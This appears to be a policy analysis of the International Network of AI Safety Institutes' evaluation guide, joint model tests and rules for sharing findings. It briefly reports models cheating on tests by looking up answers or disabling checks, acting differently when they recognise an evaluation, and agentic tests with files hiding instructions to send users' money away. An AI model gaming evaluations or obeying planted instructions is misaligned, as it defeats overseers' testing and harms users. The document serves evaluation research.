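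**Elicitation.** Evaluators should divide a benchmark's questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring the model's behaviour, 70–80% for improving their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. If they tuned and scored on the same questions, they might find prompts that suit only those questions, and the score would exaggerate the model's ability.

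The precaution makes the final test less precise. With a benchmark of 200 questions, about 50 would be left for that test. If the model got half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the full 200. Members therefore treat the percentages for each set as a rule of thumb and say that the number of questions in each matters more. They also want evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on and any attempts to get around them.

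To debug a test, evaluators should begin with small runs and read the transcripts, because an average score can hide serious faults. A model may cheat by searching for the answers online or disabling the checks on its work. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and evaluators should not assume it hasn't recognised one just because it doesn't say so.

Sometimes the copy of the model being tested is at fault, for example because a provider has compressed it to save computing power. To catch this, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores or other evaluations. The check is practical, but it gives the developer's figures some influence over an independent test. To limit this influence, members ask evaluators to investigate large discrepancies without assuming that the developer is right.

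### What the guide leaves out

Several omissions concern evidence that a safety regulator would particularly want:

- **Red-teaming** of a model's safeguards.
- **Agentic tests**, which show what a model does when it can use tools and carry out long tasks.
- **Expert assessment**, in which specialists judge whether a model can do their work to a professional standard.
- **Propensity tests**, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to whether it can.
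- **Human uplift studies**, which measure how much more people can do with a model than with, for example, an internet search.
- **Building new tests**, which evaluators need when no existing benchmark covers a danger.
- **Interpretation of results**, which includes deciding what a score means for the people who have to act on it.

A multiple-choice test can show that a model knows a lot of biology, but only an uplift study can measure how much that knowledge would help a novice in a laboratory. Similarly, the 2026 incidents at Hugging Face and on the German wiki involved agents acting through tools, which the guide does not cover. Members say that many of their recommendations also apply to agents and refer readers to other publications for the rest.

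Most of the February consensus on languages and cultures is also missing from the guide. Its introduction mentions that people use AI across languages, but none of its recommendations explains how to test for differences between them.

### Narrower than its American source

The ten governments agreed on less than the United States had already proposed in NIST AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmarks. The guide openly builds on that draft, and its two main parts correspond to the draft's first two sections. It has no equivalent of the third section, on analysing and reporting results, apart from scattered advice on matters such as uncertainty. NIST also intended its draft for developers and for companies that deploy AI, and included agents in its scope.

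Both documents focus on capabilities. In March 2026, Princeton University researchers commenting on the American draft urged NIST to make reliability an equally important objective, because accuracy alone is not enough.

Much of the guide's detail on elicitation comes from British work. Its three-way division of questions draws on a protocol from the UK institute, and it uses the term "capability elicitation" where the American draft uses "performance optimisation". The guide also recommends Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Moonshot, and refers to Singapore's starter kit for testing applications.

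A footnote names the three standards that Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice sets for evaluations. The guide can help an outside evaluator meet these standards, but a developer could not show that it had complied with the Code just by following the guide, which has no criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

### Did one member set the limit?

A government that dislikes strict testing could accept a demanding guide and ignore it, so Underdal's law applies less directly here than to a binding rule. Such a government might still object if it feared that the recommendations would later become law. It might also be able to block them if members seek consensus, as they appear to do. In February, members left open how flexible report templates should be because participants had not agreed.

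The network may have left out risk tolerances and duties for developers because its least demanding member would not accept them. If so, that member's position must have hardened, because all ten had endorsed the 2024 statement on risk tolerances and pre-release assessment. American policy did change in the meantime, and CAISI received its new mandate in June 2025. But a short statement of principles is easier to accept than detailed instructions, so the narrower scope does not prove that a member vetoed anything.

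At least four members were evidently willing to work on agents, so reluctance to regulate is a poor explanation for the guide leaving them out. The UK, Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise on testing agents, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). This was a year before the guide appeared, and the American draft also covers agents.

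The United States may instead have used its power to set the limit. NIST describes CAISI as the Network's founder, says the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, and promises that the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". According to NIST, the renamed centre's tasks now include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for superintelligence.

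Those statements are better evidence of what the US government wants than of what it got. NIST has a reason to emphasise its own influence, and other members may have adopted its draft because it was the best one available. The UK coordinates the Network and led the work on the guide. The final text also omits agents and a section on reporting, both of which the Americans had included. The US may have been content to leave these subjects to its own document, to which the guide refers readers, but that would mean it accepted a narrower guide rather than getting its own text adopted.

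The US is both powerful and reluctant, so it is difficult to tell which explains the outcome. The two explanations differ only where the US wants more than another member does. Agents would be such a case if another member held the guide back, but the published texts do not show whether any did.

### Beginners and easy subjects

The guide itself better supports an explanation based on its users. Members expect automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run, and they acknowledge that many evaluators will be short of money. An organisation can run an existing benchmark with free software, but it would need specialists to build a new one and many volunteers to run an uplift study. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) likewise presents the guide as help for organisations that assess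 models for governments and businesses.

These users differ from the Network's least capable members. A text for new private evaluators might also suit a government with no testing institute, but that does not mean such a government asked for it. Some of the advice is fairly advanced, such as using statistical power analysis to choose the number of questions.

This explains less well why the interpretation of results was left out. Interpreting results costs little compared with an uplift study, and beginners may need the most help with it. Members had also agreed in February that policymakers should be able to understand the conclusions. But governments with different rules have more reason to disagree about interpretation, because that is where a measurement starts to affect decisions about release.

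But interpretation may be too difficult for a first guide. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), published the same month, explains that AI systems have no universal pass mark because so much depends on where people use them. The institute suggests identifying failures that would be unacceptable however rarely they occurred, or comparing a system with its earlier versions or with human performance. Singapore could evidently publish advice that went further than the joint guide, so the guide set a minimum for the network's members.

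The same paper shows why agents might come later. Two agents can reach the right result by different routes, so a test that rewards only one sequence of steps may wrongly fail one of them. Evaluators may also have to check whether an agent did what it reported doing. Canada and France wrote papers too, on what to disclose and what to prioritise. Individual members thus wrote papers on three of the five open questions, but not on the other two, risk models and report templates.

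The idea that members started with easy subjects fits both this sequence and their plan to pay particular attention to agents next. But any omitted subject can be called difficult, so the idea is easy to defend whatever happens and isn't worth much without a firm prediction.

| Explanation | What the guidance on agents should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The least demanding member set the limit | It omits points that one member opposes, even if the US and most others want them | Drafts show that nobody objected to the omitted subjects |
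| The most powerful member set the limit | It follows American terms and scope, even where most members want something else | Other members win on points that the US contested |
| The guide suits the least capable users | It relies on existing tests, free tools and cheap checks | It assumes specialist staff and expensive test environments |
| Easy subjects came first | It covers agents in depth, and guides to harder subjects follow | Members stop at agents, or leave out parts they already know how to do |

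The July guide appears to be the Network's latest joint text as of early October 2026, so these predictions remain untested. For now, cost and difficulty explain most of the omitted types of test better than a veto does. The main evidence for a political limit is the lack of advice about interpretation.

Successive drafts with each government's comments would be much better evidence than a short guide to agents, which would be consistent with all of the first three explanations. If an early draft explained how to use an agent's test results to decide on its release, and members removed that part at one government's request, that would directly support the weakest-member hypothesis. If they removed it because the institutes could not agree on a sound method, the limit was probably scientific.

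## What did the joint tests show?

The Network has tested AI models jointly three times, in a pilot in November 2024 and in larger exercises in February and July 2025. Its members found that competent institutes could run the same test on the same model and get scores several points apart. Comparing records helped them find the causes, so the exercises were useful for agreeing on method. The exercises did not address how well a model should score before its developer may release it.

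| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual and cybersecurity exercise, February 2025 | Agentic exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| **Members with a recorded role** | The three leaders | All ten | All except the United States |
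| **Main models** | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Four unnamed models |
| **Languages** | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 in the fraud and leak tests |
| **Tasks per language** | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts on five kinds of harm, plus hacking tests | 156 tasks on fraud and leaks, plus 119 hacking tasks |
| **Graders** | Software, using known answers | A language model and people | Two language models and people |

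The scores are now out of date, because the models that the Network named all came out in 2024 and it had tested the unnamed ones by July 2025. The institutes' lessons about testing should stay useful for longer.

### The pilot and a six-point error

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and met weekly to compare their work. The organisers wanted to practise testing together, and they acknowledged that at least two of their three benchmarks were probably too easy for strong models.

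Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are the clearest example of a discrepancy and how to resolve it:

1. All three teams showed the model eight solved problems before each question and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight.
2. Singapore recorded a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.
3. The teams exchanged their code and the model's answers, then read the transcripts together.
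4. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different software rules to pick out its final answer.
5. After the teams had corrected the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Both differences can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. A model that reaches the length limit while still reasoning never gives its answer. Software that looks for "18" at the end of a response may miss it if the model ends with a sentence about 18 dollars. Singapore's correction would have changed about 63 marks on a test of 1,000 questions.

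The British and American teams had reported uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.5 points. Such figures can show how much a score might vary if a team repeated its own test, but not whether the team would make the same mistake every time. The problem became apparent only from another institute's results.

The teams also got different results on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions whose answers are not in the passage. The UK team measured a score of 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The differences came from how the teams instructed the model, not from a mistake. The American team had asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two had used basic instructions. The teams kept all three scores and reported the range, because the right amount of preparation depends on whether a government wants to measure a model's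 best or ordinary performance.

In the third test, the American team found that the model did better in English than in any of the other 13 languages, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples only in English, which may explain part of the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

In the next exercise, the members examined whether models refuse dangerous requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

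The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Another language model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then graded them independently. Where the grades differed, the human grade counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally worse than in English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

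These averages can make the automated grader look more reliable than it was. It disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, in response to a prompt about running a DNA test on another person's hair, the model gave practical advice with some cautions. The automated grader accepted this answer, but the human grader did not.

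Even a well-translated question could lose its intended meaning. Canada's graders assessed the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt about copyright involved T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so copying it there was no longer a violation. An institute in a country with a longer copyright term could correctly grade the same answer differently.

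The UK led a separate set of hacking tests, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarises. It ran Mistral Large on a public benchmark called Cybench and a private one from France, with ten attempts at each task. Japan and Korea translated the tasks. Members had learned from the pilot and agreed on their prompts beforehand, which saved time when they compared the results. The paper reports more than 130,000 test runs but not the model's success rates.

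### Agents that can use tools

Nine members took part in the agentic exercise, the Network's largest. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both parts.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others made a harmless request but included a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent's tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move.

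An agent passed a harmful task only if it refused. To pass a harmless one, it generally had to do the work safely or ask for missing information. The larger model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The smaller one averaged about 23%. Even the best result for any model and type of task was below that of the weakest category in the earlier multilingual exercise, although the two exercises used different models and questions.

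These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. One model resisted data leaks better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspected this was because it struggled to follow the hidden Farsi instructions. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

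The agents also sometimes appeared to recognise that they were in a simulation. One agent created a false identity for an official application, then described the task as an exercise and warned that people should use such simulations responsibly. Its behaviour in the test may not reliably predict what it would do with real tools.

The UK led the hacking tests, which its institute, Australia's institute and the EU AI Office each ran (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The three bodies gave two models 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode, then changed one setting at a time. In one set of runs with the standard prompt, the models solved 67.5% and 56.5% of the Intercode tasks on average, but only 10.5% and 8.2% of the Cybench tasks. The choice of benchmark affected the score more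 than any other factor.

### Why the same test gives different scores

Across the exercises, institutes found several ways in which two careful teams could reach different scores:

| Choice | How it can change the score | What the institutes found |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | Extra guidance can help a model or distract it | Reading scores in the pilot ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 |
| **Temperature** (how random the model's choice of words is) | More variety produces new ideas but also wasted steps | One model's average score on the easier hacking tasks fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings |
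| **Number of attempts** | A single attempt leaves more to luck | Each model solved about half of the easier hacking tasks on some attempts but not on others |
| **Length limit** | The model may run out of space before it answers | This contributed to the error in the pilot, but doubling a generous limit hardly helped in the hacking tests |
| **Tools and files** | A fault in the set-up can defeat a capable model | An incorrect file name made four of ten attempts at one task fail |
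| **Translation** | A name in the task may no longer match the name in the tool | Some agents could not run the translated tools |
| **Grader** | Software may accept an answer that a person would reject | Automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of agent tasks |

Using identical settings does not always solve the problem. In the hacking tests, one model's success fell as the temperature rose, while the other's barely changed. The testers had also limited the second model to its more probable words, so the same temperature added less randomness to its answers. Seah and colleagues recommend trying out settings for each model before a full test. Their report's detailed results and list of key findings contradict each other about which model was sensitive to temperature.

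Most of the other settings made no clear difference to the hacking scores, but the institutes tested only two models and a few variations. The agents could often work around a change. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, a programming language, the agents ran it with another tool. This sometimes took many times as much computation, so an institute with a tighter limit on computation might have recorded a failure.

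Grading is probably the most serious problem for tests of agents. If an automated grader disagrees with people on 20% of tasks and is always more lenient when it does, it raises the pass rate by 20 points, almost as much as the difference between the two models' average scores in the fraud and leak tests. In practice the errors partly cancel out, but the automated graders were more lenient than people in most languages.

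Comparisons will probably become harder as institutes test more complex systems. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to a group of agents adds sources of variation. Exchanging code and logs, the pilot's remedy, should still help, but an agent's log can contain hundreds of messages, compared with a few lines for a maths answer.

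### Leaders and followers

Singapore and the UK did much of the work that determined how the joint tests ran. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to code each member's part in each exercise. They had 29 records, one for each of the ten members in each of the three exercises, except that the United States took no part in the agentic exercise. Three researchers coded the records separately and then resolved their disagreements.

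Members led an exercise or part of one in 8 of the 29 records. In another 5 they ran models without leading, and in 9 they contributed in other ways, mostly by translating, grading or analysing results. The remaining 7 all come from the pilot, whose report names only its three leaders.

| Members | Exercises they helped design | Exercises in which they ran models | Exercises they led |
|---|---|---|---|
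| Singapore and the United Kingdom | All three | All three | All three |
| Japan and the United States | One | One | One |
| Australia | Two | Two | None |
| France | Two | One | None |
| South Korea | One | One | None |
| EU AI Office | None | One | None |
| Kenya | One | None | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Members ran models themselves in 13 records and helped design the tests in 14. Those who did one usually did the other, and leaders always did both. In seven records, members had access only through a leader, so they worked on answers another institute had obtained. They could check how that institute had graded the answers, but they could not change a prompt and run the test again.

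In the multilingual exercise, Kenya graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the agentic exercise, it also wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the grading system. Kenya therefore influenced the questions but did not gain the means to test a model by itself. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

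Money does not fully explain these roles. Canada is far richer than Kenya, but neither ran models in any recorded test. Canada may have chosen to specialise in languages, and the reports may have left out some of its work. The same may be true of Kenya, so the records don't show which countries were unable to do more.

Adan and colleagues observe that the automated graders in the agentic exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the members best placed to notice this had little control over the graders. They do not claim that one caused the other. The multilingual exercise gives a reason to doubt a causal link, since the automated grader did worst in Japanese even though Japan was one of the exercise's leaders.

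The less capable members did not hold the exercises back. The number of members known to have run models rose from three in the pilot to four and then six, and those that ran none could still contribute tasks and language skills because a joint test can divide the work. A binding rule requiring every member to carry out the same test would be much harder for an institute without its own computing power to meet.

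The other members also did not have to wait for the United States. It had already moved from leading the pilot to commenting on the hacking results in February 2025, and the other nine members ran the July exercise without it, though they used a version of Cybench that the American centre had prepared. The United States stayed in the Network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those at the July meeting where the members published the results, and the American centre hosted the Network's next meeting that December.

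### Agreement on method, not on strictness

A joint test can show why two scores differ and whether other institutes can reproduce a result, but governments would still have to decide what score to require. Suppose a law set a pass mark of 95% on the pilot's mathematics test. Correcting the method, in this case Singapore's code, would have turned a fail into a pass. But running the test again would not settle how strict the law should be, such as whether the pass mark should be 95% or 90%.

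Small differences in method can still decide a legal outcome. Even after the correction, the model would have failed in Britain with 94.8% and passed in the United States with 96.4%. Regulators that want a shared pass mark would therefore need either to specify the test much more closely than those that only want to compare results, or to agree on what to do when a score falls near the pass mark.

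Grading rules can also make a test more or less strict. In some tasks, an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders counted this as a failure, but some automated graders passed it because the agent had not finished. Graders also had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Members can write a common rule for such cases, but a rule that accepts partial compliance sets a more lenient standard, even if it appears in a technical manual.

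In February 2025, the Network warned readers not to use its test results to judge whether a model was unsafe or ready for release. Because a poor score had no consequences for any developer, it was easier for governments with different policies to take part. For the same reason, the exercises are weak evidence of how members would behave if a result could keep a product off the market.

The joint tests are also weak evidence about access and disclosure. Anyone could download the models that the Network named, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission to test them or share the results. The institutes withheld the names of the models in the agentic exercise, and in the multilingual exercise they named the two models but not which had scored worse. Testing an unreleased model would have required them to decide how much of a developer's confidential information each institute could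 share with the others.

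## How much should regulators tell one another and the public?

Regulators can usually publish how they test models and a summary of what they find. They have stronger reasons to restrict access to test questions, details of unfixed weaknesses and unreleased models. Governments differ on what to restrict, and these differences are harder to reconcile than differences over tests, because once one government publishes something, the others can no longer keep it secret.

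Developers give regulators information about frontier models, and regulators share information with one another and the public. Regulators' access can be very unequal, as it was with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model.

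The British institute published its findings six days after the announcement, so governments without access to Mythos could at least read them. Those governments could not query the model themselves, and the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. The report still met a need because, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or classified American assessments.

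Sharing information can also reduce how much a regulator receives. Developers give Britain's institute access to their models voluntarily, and they might give it less if it passed on too much. The EU AI Office faces less of this risk because it can demand information.

### Who gains and who is harmed

| Information | Who gains from sharing | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | Regulators who want to repeat a test, and readers who want to judge it | Potential victims of misuse, if the method explains how to draw out a dangerous ability |
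| **Test items** (questions and answers) | Regulators without tests of their own | All testers, if a model learns the answers; the public, if the items contain weapons knowledge |
| **Scores** | Foreign regulators, legislators and customers | The developer, if rivals learn about an unreleased model |
| **Weaknesses found** | The developer, who can fix them, and people defending computer systems | Anyone an attacker can reach before the fix |
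| **Model access** | Regulators who want to run their own tests | The developer and its home state, if someone steals the model |
| **Incident reports** | Other possible victims, and regulators looking for patterns | The developer's reputation, and victims whose security flaws become known |

A regulator that can inspect a model's internal workings can measure the model's abilities more accurately than one that can only send it questions, but it also has more opportunity to copy the model or tamper with it.

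Test scores can be sensitive even when they reveal nothing about how to misuse a model, because a leaked score may show a rival state which line of research is worth pursuing. That intelligence probably becomes less valuable once the model is on sale and anyone can test it.

### What Britain and the United States should share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes should pass to the Network. Both institutes are close to leading developers, so they have information that other members lack. The paper gives three reasons to share it. Common evidence could bring regulators' expectations closer, so companies would face fewer conflicting demands and have fewer lenient jurisdictions to move to. Sharing could also earn other members' trust. Finally, early access to tools and research could allow other institutes to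 help with problems that Britain and the United States lack the staff to solve alone.

The main risks of sharing information are that companies stop volunteering it and that leaks help rival states or criminals. Thurnherr also mentions the staff time that sharing takes and the danger of a "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and misses the same faults. An institute may also find it harder to change a strategy after others have adopted it.

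Under the proposal, the institutes should share information with the Network unless it could include sensitive proprietary material or, if leaked, could advance capabilities research or threaten national security. They should withhold such information for now and decide unclear cases one at a time.

| Information | Proposal | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute, and research plans | Share | Others can build up faster and avoid duplicate work |
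| Standards for evaluations | Share | Members can discuss tests on a common basis |
| Standards for estimating risks | Share | Members can agree on how likely a danger is, even if each sets its own limit |
| Testing software | Share | Others can contribute sooner |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Share | A joint reporting system becomes easier to build |
| Early safety and evaluation research | Case by case | It may also help people make models more capable |
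| Risk estimates and forecasts | Case by case | They may give a criminal a reason to seek access to a model |
| Detailed test methods | Case by case | They may teach others to draw out dangerous abilities |
| Test results, once the model is on the market | Case by case | Too much detail may upset the developer |
| Test results before release, and access to unreleased models | Withhold for now | They may help commercial or geopolitical rivals |
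| Model weights, private data and other trade secrets | Withhold for now | The same danger, in a more serious form |
| Reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withhold for now | They may expose weaknesses that help someone steal a model |

Britain and the United States could still share the withheld items with particular allies. An item's category can also change over time. For example, a pre-release test result moves from "withhold" to "case by case" on the day the model comes out.

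Thurnherr's ratings are judgements, not measurements of how often institutes leak or how companies respond. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and that the advice depends on conditions that may not last. The Network's work so far fits the proposal fairly well. Members have exchanged testing software and agreed on general methods, and anyone could download the models they named in their joint tests. But this was also the easiest information to share, so the fit does not show that members followed the same reasoning.

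### Canada's case for openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends maximum transparency by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026), then considers what evaluators need to withhold. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose the test's purpose, method, model settings and uncertainty, much as the Network's texts recommend. They should also disclose any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer. A score alone is not enough, because on a test of 100 questions a model that scores 87 may be no better than one that scores 83.

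The institute would withhold dangerous datasets, techniques for defeating a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might use in training. Evaluators can instead explain how they built and checked a dataset, describe its contents in general terms, and perhaps add harmless examples. Withholding only a few questions would not protect a test for long, because a developer can use the public questions to generate similar ones. Evaluators will therefore probably have to withhold a large proportion of the questions, according to the paper.

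What evaluators disclose also depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. The institute lists the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive methods for bypassing safeguards. Thurnherr is more cautious and would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods.

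The two papers differ most over developers' commercial information. One of Thurnherr's two questions is about this information, but the Canadian list of things to withhold omits it. The Canadian advice works well for material an institute creates itself, such as a test or a scoring rule, but is less helpful when the institute has promised a company confidentiality in return for access.

### The strongest case for secrecy

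For tests of biological dangers, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* takes the opposite default from Canada's. The Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will neither help someone cause harm nor draw attention to a dangerous idea.

Under one proposal, the public would learn the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limits. Trusted experts and governments could also see detailed methods and full accounts of how an attack might unfold. Specific weaknesses would go only to those who need them, such as the developer or a national-security agency, until someone had fixed them or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed.

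The best argument for this approach is that regulators can correct excessive secrecy later but cannot take back a publication. They also cannot know how dangerous a result is until they have it, and the most successful safety tests may produce the most dangerous findings. Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. If each government independently has a 2% chance of leaking a secret in a year, sharing it with the other nine members of the Network carries a risk of about 17%.

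The argument for secrecy is strongest for a specific weakness that nobody has fixed. It is weaker for scores and general methods, because keeping those secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer secrecy, although the Forum reports that the experts it consulted disagreed with one another. Many of them wanted evaluators to publish how they had enhanced a model for a test, information the proposal would share only within trusted networks.

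The Forum also creates a problem by letting the level of secrecy depend on the result. If an institute publishes reassuring results and withholds alarming ones, people, including attackers, will start to read its silence as a warning. The institute can avoid much of this by deciding before the test what it will publish regardless of the result, such as a general level of risk.

Technology may reduce conflict between developers and testers. *Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of proprietary systems needs privacy on both sides, and discusses cryptographic and hardware-based approaches. In principle, a developer could run a regulator's test without seeing the questions or revealing the model's weights, but the two would still have to agree on who may see the result.

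### Why disclosure is harder to reconcile than testing

A government can run stricter tests than its neighbours without changing theirs, but it cannot keep a finding secret once another government publishes it. Secrecy is therefore a weakest-link good in Hirshleifer's sense, because a finding stays secret only if every holder keeps it secret.

A promise of confidentiality may not reassure a cautious government. Its partner could later be forced to disclose the information by a freedom-of-information law or a parliament that can demand documents, or a new minister could decide that the public should know.

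Suppose three institutes, Open, Middle and Cautious, each have eight different findings, graded from 1 (least sensitive) to 8 (most sensitive). Open publishes everything it has, including what others send it. Middle will let its own findings be published up to grade 5, and Cautious only up to grade 2. Middle and Cautious would each share all eight of their findings with any partner that kept them secret.

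If every finding must go to all three regulators, whatever Middle and Cautious share becomes public, so Middle contributes five findings and Cautious two. They would have published these anyway, so the network adds nothing. A rule requiring all three to share the same grades would have to stop at grade 2, since Cautious would refuse anything higher. Open and Middle could still publish more of their own work, but they could not make Cautious publish more.

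Cautious contributes two findings and receives thirteen, eight from Open and five from Middle. Open and Middle may resent that, but withholding their own findings would leave everyone less informed.

Three other arrangements change the result:

- **Tiers of access.** Middle and Cautious form an inner group and exchange all their findings in confidence. Open receives only what they are willing to publish.
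- **Consent of the originator.** Open agrees not to publish or pass on a finding without permission from the institute that supplied it, and the others believe it.
- **Methods without items.** The institutes describe how they made a finding without revealing the questions or the details. Suppose that such a description is three grades less sensitive than the finding itself. Cautious can then publish its methods for grades 3 to 5, and Middle for grades 6 to 8.

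| Arrangement | Open learns from the others | Middle learns from the others | Cautious learns from the others | The public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to everyone | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Inner tier of Middle and Cautious | 7 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Consent of the originator | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Methods without items | 7, plus 6 methods | 10, plus 3 methods | 13, plus 3 methods | 15, plus 6 methods |

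Tiers and originator consent help regulators but give the public no more information. Publishing test methods helps both, and does not require Open to promise secrecy. These arrangements can be combined. For instance, regulators could share weaknesses within an inner tier and publish descriptions of the tests that found them.

As AI improves, it may become harder to describe a method without giving away its details. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of whether coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited information, and considered what this meant for controls on access. If agents can do this reliably, they may be able to work out details that a publisher deliberately left out of a general description.

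### Tiers and consent in practice

In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The results became public that November, after the release. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert hacking tasks and 36% of those at the next level, and testers got it to give answers it should have refused. Other governments could use these findings even though they had not had early access to the model.

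Membership of the inner tier proved less secure in 2026. On 12 June, the US government barred all non-US nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban was meant to keep the models' capabilities from attackers, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it also applied to people defending partner countries against cyberattacks. The government lifted it less than three weeks later.

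At the Network's July meeting in Seoul, delegates asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026). Such a warning would have been much less sensitive than the models themselves.

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI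 developers not share models*.

Thurnherr had treated Britain and the United States as a pair with privileged access to information. These events left Britain waiting for American permission, even though nobody had accused its institute of leaking. Requiring the originator's consent can protect a secret, but it also lets the originator's government decide who learns about a danger and when.

Critics of the British institute drew a different lesson from the Mythos 5.1 case. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and called for mandatory tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* points out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so one refusal might not amount to a policy. A British law could put pressure on a company that wanted to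 sell its model in Britain, but it would do less to secure access to a model offered only in the United States, particularly if the US government objected.

### Incident warnings

Regulators may find it easier to share reports of incidents than to share models, because a warning can be useful without including every detail. If a government learns that an AI agent has attacked hospital computers, it can tell others the type of attack and the affected software, then explain the exact technique once the hospitals have fixed the vulnerability.

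Mengesha describes two arrangements that could help. International health rules require governments to report certain signals within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard categories for nuclear incidents, so governments need not argue over terms in a crisis. Mengesha's proposed registry of emergency plans would also be tiered, with scenarios widely available and specific responses visible only to the relevant organisations.

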